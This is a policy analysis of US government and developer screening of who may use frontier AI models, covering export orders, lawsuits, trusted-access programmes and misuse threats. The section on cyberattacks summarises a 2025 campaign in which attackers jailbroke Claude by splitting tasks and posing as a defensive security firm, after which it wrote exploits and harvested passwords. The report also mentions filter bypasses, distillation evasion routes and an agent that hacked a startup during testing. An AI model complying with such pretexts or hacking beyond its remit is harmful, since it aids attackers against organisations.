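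Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could instead publish a control in a temporary category of its export list, listing the technical features that concern it. Every developer could then check its model against the same threshold. This would not settle whether remote use is an export, but it would end the practice of making rules for one company at a time.

### How voluntary is "voluntary"?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Conner makes the fullest case that the government now effectively licenses frontier models. He argues that officials now decide what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, but it did so two weeks after seeing the government force Anthropic's models offline.

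The timing alone is weak evidence. GPT-5.6 was also good at finding flaws in software, which could explain why officials worried about both companies in the same month. Kessler's testimony in July is better evidence, because it shows the official in charge of export controls telling developers what might happen if they declined to volunteer. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order.

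Refusing a government demand had already put Anthropic's military business at risk. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused the new terms on 26 February because it wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Five days later, Hegseth determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and the department then ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

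Lawfare explained that two statutes allow the government to exclude a supplier on these grounds. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in two courts. In California, Judge Lin found in August that they were "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the government's supporting record as "slim".

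The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on 25 September in the case under the other statute, upholding the exclusion with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk in its systems. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thought in November that the full court would probably agree to reconsider, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

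This affair is only indirectly relevant to user screening. It concerned what the military buys, and a government can drop a supplier without having any power over that supplier's other customers. The appeals ruling came three months after OpenAI accepted the limited preview, so it can't have influenced that decision, although the March designation might have. The ruling makes one form of pressure safer for the government to use again. Developers with large federal contracts have more to fear from that pressure than developers with none.

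There is also evidence that the arrangement is less coercive than Conner suggests. OpenAI complained openly and still got its general release within two weeks. Altman announced the limited preview on X as "Bad news" and said it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A company that feared punishment for dissent would probably have kept quiet. But OpenAI objected while doing what the government asked, which is much safer than refusing.

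The government describes its dealings with Anthropic as cooperation. In his letter of 26 June, quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had "worked with the US government to address risks" and made "significant progress". He gave a similar account when he withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The two sides did work together in late June, but Anthropic was then under an order that carried criminal penalties, so their cooperation doesn't show what would have happened if the company had been free to refuse.

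The closest thing to a test of refusal came on 12 June. According to David Sacks, as recounted by Rozenshtein, Anthropic received a binding order because it refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic's account differs, but in both accounts the company did not do what officials wanted and received the order within hours.

Developers face a request from officials who have shown that they will use compulsory powers if they are refused. This is still not quite licensing, because a licensing law would make it illegal to release a model without permission, and no US law currently does that for covered frontier models in general. In one respect it is worse for developers than a licence would be, since licensing laws usually set out criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal.

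### Challenging a decision in court

An Anthropic customer, rather than Anthropic itself, brought the first lawsuit against the June order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, saying the shutdown had done it "existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

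Legion mainly argues that no statute, including the export-control act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, gave the government this power (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). The Berman Amendment, an exception in the emergency-powers law, stops the president from using that law to restrict "informational materials". Since Lutnick's letter did not cite the emergency-powers law, the exception would matter mainly if the government later invoked that law.

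Legion also relies on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Martijn Rasser, 2026) considers this Legion's most consequential argument. The doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision against the administration's emergency tariffs. The pending Remote Access Security Act helps Legion's case because it suggests that Congress has not yet given BIS clear authority over remote use.

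A challenger would find it harder to bring an ordinary administrative-law claim that the department acted arbitrarily or ignored the evidence. Section 4821 of the export-control act exempts decisions made under the act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. The challenger therefore has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

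The government can also argue that there is nothing left to decide, because Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. Legion could answer that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. If short-lived orders regularly end before a judge can rule on them, the government can use a doubtful power for years without a court deciding whether it exists.

The most promising constitutional claims rest on the First Amendment. A developer could argue that officials restricted its model to punish it for its views. Lin said at a July hearing that the government's position in the supply-chain case seemed "at odds to me with the First Amendment". Hegseth somewhat strengthened this argument in June, when he responded to the export order by celebrating his department's break with Anthropic. A developer could also argue that a model's answers are themselves protected information, much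 as programmers once argued about encryption code.

A customer whom officials reject has a much weaker position than the developer, and the government's most informal method of screening is the hardest to challenge. If OpenAI leaves a company off a preview list, OpenAI has made the decision, and private businesses can generally choose their customers. The rejected company would have to prove that officials were responsible, even though it may not know that they ever saw its name.

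### Bills and other remedies

Anthropic does not object to government control in principle. Days before the June order, Amodei wrote that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model judged unacceptably risky in an outside assessment, provided the law guarded against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein also wanted Congress to set standards and a process. The disagreement is mostly about how the government should use this power.

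Rasser's proposal, the most detailed, would create an independent agency, with CAISI as its technical core, to review frontier models for 30 days before release. If a serious threat emerged later, the agency would have 72 hours to verify it and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to publish written findings within 30 days, a court could review them, and the order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. Remedies would depend on the danger. A narrow jailbreak might need only a patch and monitoring, while a more serious problem could justify "narrower access" and closer logging.

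Under these rules, Fable 5 might have stayed online while Anthropic fixed its filter. But CAISI has only about 30 staff, and Rasser does not explain how the agency would decide who keeps access when access is narrowed. Conner does not explain this either. He wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a power for Congress to overturn restrictions. These would help a developer whose model the government restricts more than a hospital that can't get onto the list.

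The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July after an OpenAI agent hacked a technology startup during testing, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Lieu cited the June order as proof that Washington had to "improvise with a blunt trade instrument", with no defined risk thresholds and no options short of a shutdown. The bill would give the government a better-designed control, but that control would apply to the whole model and would not settle who should be allowed to use it.

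Conner groups the Frontier Act with it as an early attempt at a legal framework but mentions no provision on users. Of the bills in this debate, the Remote Access Security Act would affect users most directly. It would expand the government's power by letting BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. That would resolve Legion's main objection to future orders, but the bill would not require BIS to publish criteria or hear appeals from individual users.

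None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress has not passed will expire when its term ends in January. The White House could address part of the problem sooner, without a vote. The executive order does not classify the rules for choosing trusted partners, so officials could publish them, set a deadline for answering applicants and give reasons when they reject one.

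## How are users chosen and checked?

Officials have not published their rules for choosing trusted partners, but developers have published much of how they vet users under their own schemes. OpenAI runs Daybreak Access, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic runs the Cyber Verification Program and Project Glasswing, whose members it selected itself. These schemes are the best available guide to what a government-requested scheme could check, although it is not publicly known whether the officials who read names in June used similar rules.

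### What a screener looks at

No document proves what somebody will do with a model, so screeners use facts that tend to go with danger or trustworthiness. Whichever facts they use, they will admit some people who would misuse the model and reject some who would not.

| Criterion | Risk it should reveal | Usual evidence | Whom it wrongly admits | Whom it wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | A foreign government could recruit or pressure the user | Passport, immigration papers | An American criminal | A Canadian who defends American hospitals |
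| Location | The user works within reach of a hostile state | Internet address, billing address, country that issued the ID | Someone who connects through another country | An honest researcher in a country the developer doesn't serve |
| Ownership | A parent company must obey a hostile government | Company registers, shareholder records | A firm that depends on a hostile state for loans or contracts | A foreign subsidiary that never shares anything with its parent |
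| Sector | Attackers could do great harm by striking there first | Listing in an official register | A power company with careless staff | A volunteer who maintains widely used software |
| Stated purpose | The user plans an attack | Description of the work, client contract | A good liar | A researcher who can't predict what the work will involve |
| Security practice | A thief could take over the account | Signed statement, audit certificate | A well-run spy agency | A small hospital with no security staff |
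| Past conduct | The user has misused such tools, or has never used them responsibly | Published research, references, account history | A first offender | A newcomer |

In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using its services if they are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it doesn't serve, such as China. It did so because, according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), governments in those places can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, wherever the companies operate. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the rule could affect.

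A majority stake is easy to define, but a state can influence a company with much less. Anthropic's wording also covers other ownership structures that give such countries control, but it does not say how to identify them. The officials who objected to a South Korean telecommunications company in the spring suspected it of ties to China, which could mean a supplier, a minority investor or an owner.

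An organisation's sector mostly indicates how much good access would do. When Mythos 5 returned in June, Anthropic described the recipients as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", Fortune reported. A power company's sector is a good reason to want it protected, but doesn't show that the company can be trusted to use the model carefully. Under Anthropic's programme, running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify a company for the highest level of access.

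Applicants can lie about their purpose, so the developers look for something to back it up. Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance. OpenAI required customers to guarantee that their applications were true, and treated a false answer as a material breach of contract. The threat of a breach claim can deter a company with assets and a reputation to lose, but it does little to deter a gang that applies through a shell company.

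Developers can enforce security practice with software more easily than the other criteria. Anthropic keeps a customer's workspace inactive until its settings meet the rules, and OpenAI checks the model of an individual user's hardware security key when the user registers it. But Anthropic relies on the customer's word about background checks on staff.

A good record is harder to fake. Anthropic accepts a recent credit in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws, as evidence that a testing firm is genuine. It prefers links it can check independently and usually won't accept a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile. But skill at finding flaws would also make a dishonest applicant dangerous, and an honest firm may have little to show in public because its clients keep its reports secret.

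### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

The June order used only one of these criteria, nationality, and Anthropic had no record of its users' nationalities. People sign up with details such as an email address and a payment card, which don't show citizenship or immigration status. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and the order took effect immediately.

Checking everyone's ID would not have been enough to establish nationality either. Anthropic accepts driver's licences as proof of identity, and so does OpenAI, according to its *API Organization Verification*. American states also issue these licences to foreigners. OpenAI accepts residence permits too, so an Iranian engineer living in London could presumably pass with a British one.

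A passport is better evidence, but it still isn't enough. The order didn't cover green-card holders, so Anthropic would have needed each user's immigration status as well as their nationality to apply it correctly.

Business customers are even harder to check, because a customer's software may send requests that no particular person typed. Suppose a bank has built a coding assistant on Fable 5 for its programmers in Dublin and Dallas. Anthropic receives all the requests under the bank's key and can't tell which city each one came from.

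Only the employer could have sorted those users, and that would have taken time. Mythos 5 was the easier case because a limited set of known organisations used it. Anthropic could in principle have asked each of them to vouch for its staff, but it could not have collected the answers in one evening.

The government avoided the problem two weeks later by approving employers instead, so nobody had to inspect a passport.

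A new ban on foreign nationals would probably cause much the same trouble today, even among the most carefully screened customers. Anthropic's current programme requires photo ID from the applicant. For an in-house testing team, Anthropic asks for the team's name, its leader and a rough headcount, which don't reveal the members' citizenship.

### The developers' own schemes

OpenAI began checking organisations in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that someone had to show a government ID from a supported country before their organisation could use certain advanced models. OpenAI now has two checks and may require either or both. Business verification compares a company's details with official records, and identity verification compares a person with their ID. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes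 it harder for one person to open many accounts.

Users who pass these checks still need Daybreak to use the strongest security tools. OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers in August, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in. Daybreak Red is for advanced, authorised security assessments, and only organisations can apply for it.

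The tiers work differently from model to model. OpenAI says Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra only Red users get looser safeguards. Red users need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model. RUSI reported in the summer that some security researchers didn't understand what sort of access developers had given them, and differences like these could cause that confusion.

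OpenAI is also vague about how it chooses users. It considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Small security companies can't tell what would meet that last criterion, though well-known ones can guess that it favours them.

OpenAI's rules for individuals are much more specific. Individuals must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and protect their account with a physical security key. A passkey saved on a phone isn't enough. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that existing members had to add a key by 1 September 2026, but OpenAI now gives the deadline as 1 October.

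Anthropic first gave the hand-picked members of Project Glasswing access to its most capable cyber models, and later invited applications. When it expanded the project, each new member had to meet security requirements before getting access. The Cyber Verification Program is the broader route to access. Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, and the programme's three tiers loosen those blocks by different amounts (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

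| Tier | Work it opens up | Who can apply | Most users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

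All three tiers include the Mythos models, so a freelance researcher with Defense Access can use the same model as a power grid's testers, but with stricter filters. No tier permits extortion, election interference, physical damage or the mass destruction of data.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also says that the company reviews every Specialized Access application "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Defense Access and Red Team Access appear to be on rung 1 of the ladder, where the developer applies its own rules. Specialized Access must be higher, since officials help review individual applicants. It is unclear whether they can veto an applicant.

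### From application to withdrawal

The steps below combine these schemes with what happened in June. A step is "documented" if a developer's 2026 rules or an official letter describes it, and "inferred" if it was reasoned out to fill a gap.

1. **Application or nomination (partly inferred).** In the developers' programmes, an owner or administrator of the organisation's account submits one application for the whole organisation. For the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI apparently picked the candidates itself, so a company that wanted to take part had no form to fill in.

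2. **Proof of identity and authority (documented).** Both developers use an identity-checking company called Persona. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks organisations for a legal name, address and registration number. The person applying must show a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI may also require evidence that the person has authority to act for the company.

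3. **Sanctions and ownership checks (partly inferred).** OpenAI's business reviews may include "compliance or risk screening". This probably covers US sanctions lists, because American companies generally can't do business with anyone on them. Anthropic's ownership rule is public, but its list of required documents doesn't include a shareholder register. Anthropic or Persona presumably looks up the owners elsewhere, which would work better for a listed company than for a private one.

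4. **Review of purpose (documented).** Applicants describe their security work and how they will use the model. At OpenAI, internal "eligibility and suitability checks" follow the business check, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Anthropic asks for more proof as the tier rises. A Specialized Access applicant has to show that it has permission to test critical systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access.

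5. **Government decision (documented, but not the reasoning).** Officials attached a list of approved organisations to the Mythos 5 letter, and they help to review Specialized Access. What they look for is a matter of inference. The South Korean case suggests that they compare names with intelligence about foreign ties, which a developer could not do for itself.

6. **Credentials tied to particular people (documented).** OpenAI's approval covers a named organisation, its keys and specific user accounts, and the customer may not share them with outsiders. Under Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, an approval does nothing until an administrator assigns it to a group of people. If a customer exceeds its limit for Red Team Access, all its workspaces lose their special access until the number comes down.

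7. **Monitoring (documented).** Anthropic normally keeps data from everyone in its programme so that it can look for misuse, and people review what the automated systems flag. OpenAI's customers must report any suspected misuse of their credentials immediately.

8. **Renewal and withdrawal (withdrawal documented, renewal inferred).** Both developers reserve the right to cut off a customer, as Lutnick did for the Mythos 5 list. Neither developer describes a regular renewal date, but new conditions can have the same effect. From 15 December 2026, for example, Anthropic will require Defense Access customers to use phishing-resistant login and will ban long-lived API keys. Customers who don't keep up will presumably lose access.

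Refused applicants can do little about it. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days and recommends doing so if they have stronger evidence. OpenAI sometimes offers another attempt, but its support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, staff told a rejected applicant that the programme allowed neither retries nor appeals at the time. Persona had accepted the applicant's ID, but an ID check only confirms who someone is, and the developer can still refuse access.

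OpenAI has also made mistakes in the other direction. It removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification process, apologised, and told them to apply again.

### A ten-person firm applies

A hypothetical security firm in Ohio has ten employees. Hospitals pay it to attack their computer systems and report the weaknesses. Eight of the employees are Americans, and the other two, a Canadian and a Chinese citizen, are on work visas. The firm buys its AI through Amazon Bedrock and wants a model that can write exploits.

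Under a government-approved list like the one for Mythos 5, the firm gets access only if it is on the list. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which companies would be selected. Officials could easily overlook a firm this small, and it had no public way to apply.

If the firm is on the list, both foreign employees can use the model. The government said it feared that Chinese military intelligence might get access, but the exemption treats the Chinese employee the same as the Canadian. If the firm isn't listed, nobody there can use the model, including the eight Americans. The June order never legally covered them, but Anthropic restored access only to approved organisations. Buying through Amazon wouldn't help even if Amazon were listed, because the exemption quoted by Axios covers an organisation's employees and doesn't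 mention its customers.

Published criteria give the firm something to work with. Under Anthropic's rules it needs Red Team Access, and there is a route for small testing firms that lack a CVE credit or a recognised accreditation. The firm must supply all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old;
- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security;
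- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

It must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and several other protections. A bank would have most of these already, but a ten-person firm might have to buy new laptops and hire a consultant.

The two foreign employees are not an obstacle, because Anthropic's published rules for the programme have no nationality test. The ownership rule applies to the firm's owners, so a Chinese employee doesn't trigger it.

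The reseller is the bigger problem. Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of safety flags, which Anthropic requires by default, so only customers with an exemption from data retention can use the programme there. Our firm would probably have to move to another service, such as Claude Platform on AWS. Before applying, the firm would then need to link its Amazon account to an Anthropic account, so Anthropic would learn who the reseller's customer is.

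Even then, approval covers only the firm's own systems. To test a hospital's systems, the firm must apply again to offer a "managed service", in which its staff operate the model and review all work before the hospital receives it. Anthropic aims to answer that application in about a week. If Anthropic made every decision on time, the firm could start work for clients roughly three weeks after first applying, but Red Team reviews are currently running late. The firm might get Defense Access in the meantime.

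OpenAI would be less strict about the firm's use of a reseller, since approved Daybreak Red customers can use GPT-5.6 Cyber through Bedrock. But it would be stricter about client work. It limits Daybreak to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services", which are this firm's whole business, so the firm would have to try OpenAI's separate partner programme.

Customers also take on a financial risk. Under the participant terms that OpenAI used in August 2026, a customer had to cover claims from third parties if someone used its credentials in breach of the rules. The usual limits on the customer's liability didn't apply, so a stolen login could bankrupt a firm of ten people.

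Companies can grade access by capability, limiting what each user receives from the model. Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from letting someone instruct a model directly, and that giving them only a result, such as a software patch, is much safer. Since August, businesses on its Enterprise plan have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their own code for flaws and suggest repairs, but they cannot prompt the model. OpenAI has said it is also working on access matched to the risk of a "customer, user, or workload".

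If the firm bought that plan, it could scan its own software without proving it was a genuine security company, and its employees' nationalities wouldn't matter. A new export order might make nationality matter, because indirect use by foreign staff could count as a deemed export, as Greenberg Traurig warned.

But to do the work it sells, the firm has to write exploits and try them on a hospital's network, and graded access doesn't let unvetted users do this with the model. The hospital would gain more from graded access than the firm would, because it could find and repair flaws in its own code without hiring anyone who knows how to attack it.

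Published criteria therefore suit the firm best, despite the paperwork. It can find out before applying that it needs a second certified tester, for example, and train one. However, Anthropic warns that meeting its published requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

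## What does screening protect against, and how well?

Screening is meant to stop criminals and hostile states from using a model for cyberattacks, stop anyone from using it to make a biological weapon, keep rival developers from copying its abilities, and give defenders time to repair their systems before everyone else gets the model. There are well-documented cases of cyberattacks and copying, but the evidence for the biological threat comes mostly from test scores. In the best-documented cases, the culprits used models on general sale, which a limited preview or an approved list would not have covered.

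### Cyberattacks

Someone who wants to use a hosted model to break into a company has to open an account, get the model to carry out their requests, and keep using it until the attack succeeds. Screening can turn attackers away at the first step, or make them provide an ID, a company registration and a payment record. Investigators can use these records later, and a banned attacker needs a new identity to come back.

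In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the activity "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group picked about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It then built software that ran Claude Code with little supervision. Claude surveyed the targets' systems, wrote exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in), collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

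Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. The group got into a small number of its targets. Claude also made mistakes, such as making up passwords and presenting public information as secret. All of this comes from Anthropic, whose account both embarrassed the company and advertised its model's abilities.

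Claude's training should have made it refuse. The attackers got round that by splitting the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling Claude it worked for a genuine security firm doing defensive tests. Telling a model such a story is easy, but a human reviewer in one of today's trusted access programmes would ask for proof. That would probably defeat a small gang, though an intelligence service could register a company, wait a year and find some clients, or recruit a firm that already has them.

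Anthropic caught the group by monitoring account activity. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. Identity checks might have sped this up by linking the accounts. But the group used a commercial product, so if only users of the newest model had been screened, the group could have continued with the previous one.

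Whether the newest model deserves special treatment depends on how much more capable it is than existing models. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for real flaws, while producing only about a third as much text. But GPT-5.6 Sol completed no attack in the browser tests, and OpenAI considered it better at helping people find and fix flaws than at "reliably carrying out end-to-end attacks".

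That finding is more reassuring about novices than about professionals. OpenAI tested whether Sol could complete an attack by itself. Sol could not, but it did produce some of the building blocks, and a skilled team might be able to assemble them into an attack. The spies of 2025 made the key decisions themselves, so they didn't need a model that could work alone.

### Was Fable 5 more dangerous than its rivals?

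Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works at the AI security startup Corridor, thinks the government acted against a danger that was already widespread. He organised an open letter asking officials to lift the June order. The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media.

In a podcast interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos said Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find individual flaws and write short pieces of code proving that a flaw was real. They had not got it to do what Mythos does best, which is to work for hours through something as large as the core of the Linux operating system and then write a complete attack. He said two other public models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, would do what Amazon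 had asked without any filter to get past. Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

Officials, however, reasoned that if American researchers could get past Fable 5's filters within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's summary. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, adds that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

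The two sides were partly judging different things. Stamos looked at what Amazon had extracted from Fable 5, while officials may have worried about the abilities the filter was still blocking. Fable 5 shares the same base as Mythos 5, which Stamos himself considers almost certainly the best model for finding bugs. If one trick worked in the first week, another might have unlocked the remaining abilities. However, Anthropic had also trained Fable 5 itself to refuse offensive work, as a second defence, and Amazon did not claim to have obtained Mythos's full abilities.

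Stamos guaranteed that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on the day he spoke, could do everything Fable 5 had been withdrawn for. In an assessment completed three weeks later, CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, a model from February, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. But in its full assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" and placed it below Opus 4.8.

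CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit Stamos's claim about modest tasks, though they don't settle the matter because CAISI did not try Amazon's exact requests. They don't support the broader idea that Chinese models were already as good. Stamos's position is also in some tension with his reason for regretting the loss of Fable 5, which was that it had looked very promising for automated defence. A model that is much better than its rivals for defenders is likely to be better for attackers too. His argument is strong against shutting down Fable 5 over that jailbreak, but weaker against vetting the users of Mythos 5, which he agreed was the better tool and which had fewer safeguards.

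### Biological misuse

In biology, screening would apply when a user asks for help that a filter normally blocks, such as altering a virus. A vaccine researcher could show evidence of their employer and project to have the filter loosened. Someone without a laboratory or a plausible reason would keep the ordinary, restricted model.

Models raise concern because they now outperform experts with doctorates on some chemistry and biology tasks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But a high score doesn't show how much a model would help a novice make a pathogen, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. For screening itself, this area has no case comparable to the 2025 espionage case, in which investigators could follow an attacker's account from the first request to the ban.

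The case for screening in biology therefore rests on how bad the worst outcome could be. An epidemic can't be reversed the way a company can restore its computers from backups. Because the harm could be so great, even a small reduction in the odds of an epidemic could justify turning away many honest people, and relatively few people need a model's help with dangerous viruses.

Open-weight models weaken this protection too. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with, and anyone who runs the model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards. The publicly known reasons for the June measures concerned hacking and foreign intelligence, so any protection against biological misuse was at most a side benefit.

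### Distillation by rivals

To distill a model, a rival developer needs a very large number of its answers. Screening could keep the rival from collecting them by refusing it accounts and by making it expensive to open thousands of accounts under different names.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer might send that many in a few months, so a limit on each account's use would not have caught the average one. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to the law and policy journal Just Security.

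The government added its own findings in September with NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps to protect American networks. The three agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. They described several ways in which these companies got access:

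- they bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers;
- they went through cloud providers, and through aggregators that offer many models and hide details about the user;
- they used "transfer stations", grey-market services that pass requests along and disguise where they come from.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that the firms also used fraudulent accounts, and that their systems switched to another route automatically when a developer blocked one. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The agencies wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, not that it had ordered them.

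According to the agencies, Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counted 18 American models that Moonshot allegedly distilled, and reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, had already made the accusation about Fable 5 in June. Fable 5 was on sale for three days that month. If the date is right, Moonshot collected its data very quickly, and a ban on foreigners imposed on the fourth day came too late to stop it.

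The agencies' list for Moonshot doesn't include Mythos 5, which was open only to selected organisations. Its absence is some of the best evidence that screening works against distillation, though the evidence is weak. Moonshot may not have tried to copy Mythos 5, or may have done so without the agencies noticing. But large-scale copying should be easier to spot among a few hundred known organisations than among hundreds of millions of users.

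For models on general sale, the agencies put little weight on identity. Their three immediate recommendations are to detect suspicious activity, share intelligence between companies, and "subtly alter" the answers given to suspected distillers. All three apply after an account has been opened. The Next Web objected to altering answers because developers would sometimes suspect ordinary customers, who would then get worse answers without knowing it. Screening also wrongly refuses some customers, but they know they have been refused and can look elsewhere.

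Distillation also matters for the other aims of screening. Anthropic argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so a rival can spread dangerous abilities widely without those protections. The company has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest.

### Ways round the checks

A false or borrowed identity is the simplest way past a check. A White House memo by Kratsios, quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, describes distillers using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". An ID check makes each of those accounts harder to get, particularly if each person can verify only one. It does much less to stop a spy who needs a single account, because someone who lends the spy their identity can pass the check with their own passport and face.

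Resellers cause a different problem, because the developer may not know who their customers are. Unless the reseller does its own checks and shares the results, the developer's screening covers the reseller but not the people who use the model through it.

An attacker with stolen credentials can skip the application. The group that used Claude in 2025 collected usernames and passwords from its targets, and could plausibly steal the login to an approved company's AI account next time. Developers now require some users to use physical security keys and short-lived API keys, which help protect against this. These measures probably do more against a foreign intelligence service than another question on the application form would.

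An insider already has a valid login. When the government approved organisations for Mythos 5, it also let in their employees, and a large bank or technology company has thousands of them. Checks on an organisation reveal very little about any one employee. Only monitoring, or a cap on the number of people with access, reduces the risk of insider misuse.

### Switching to another model

An attacker who can't get past any of these checks can switch to a different model, though it may be less capable. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

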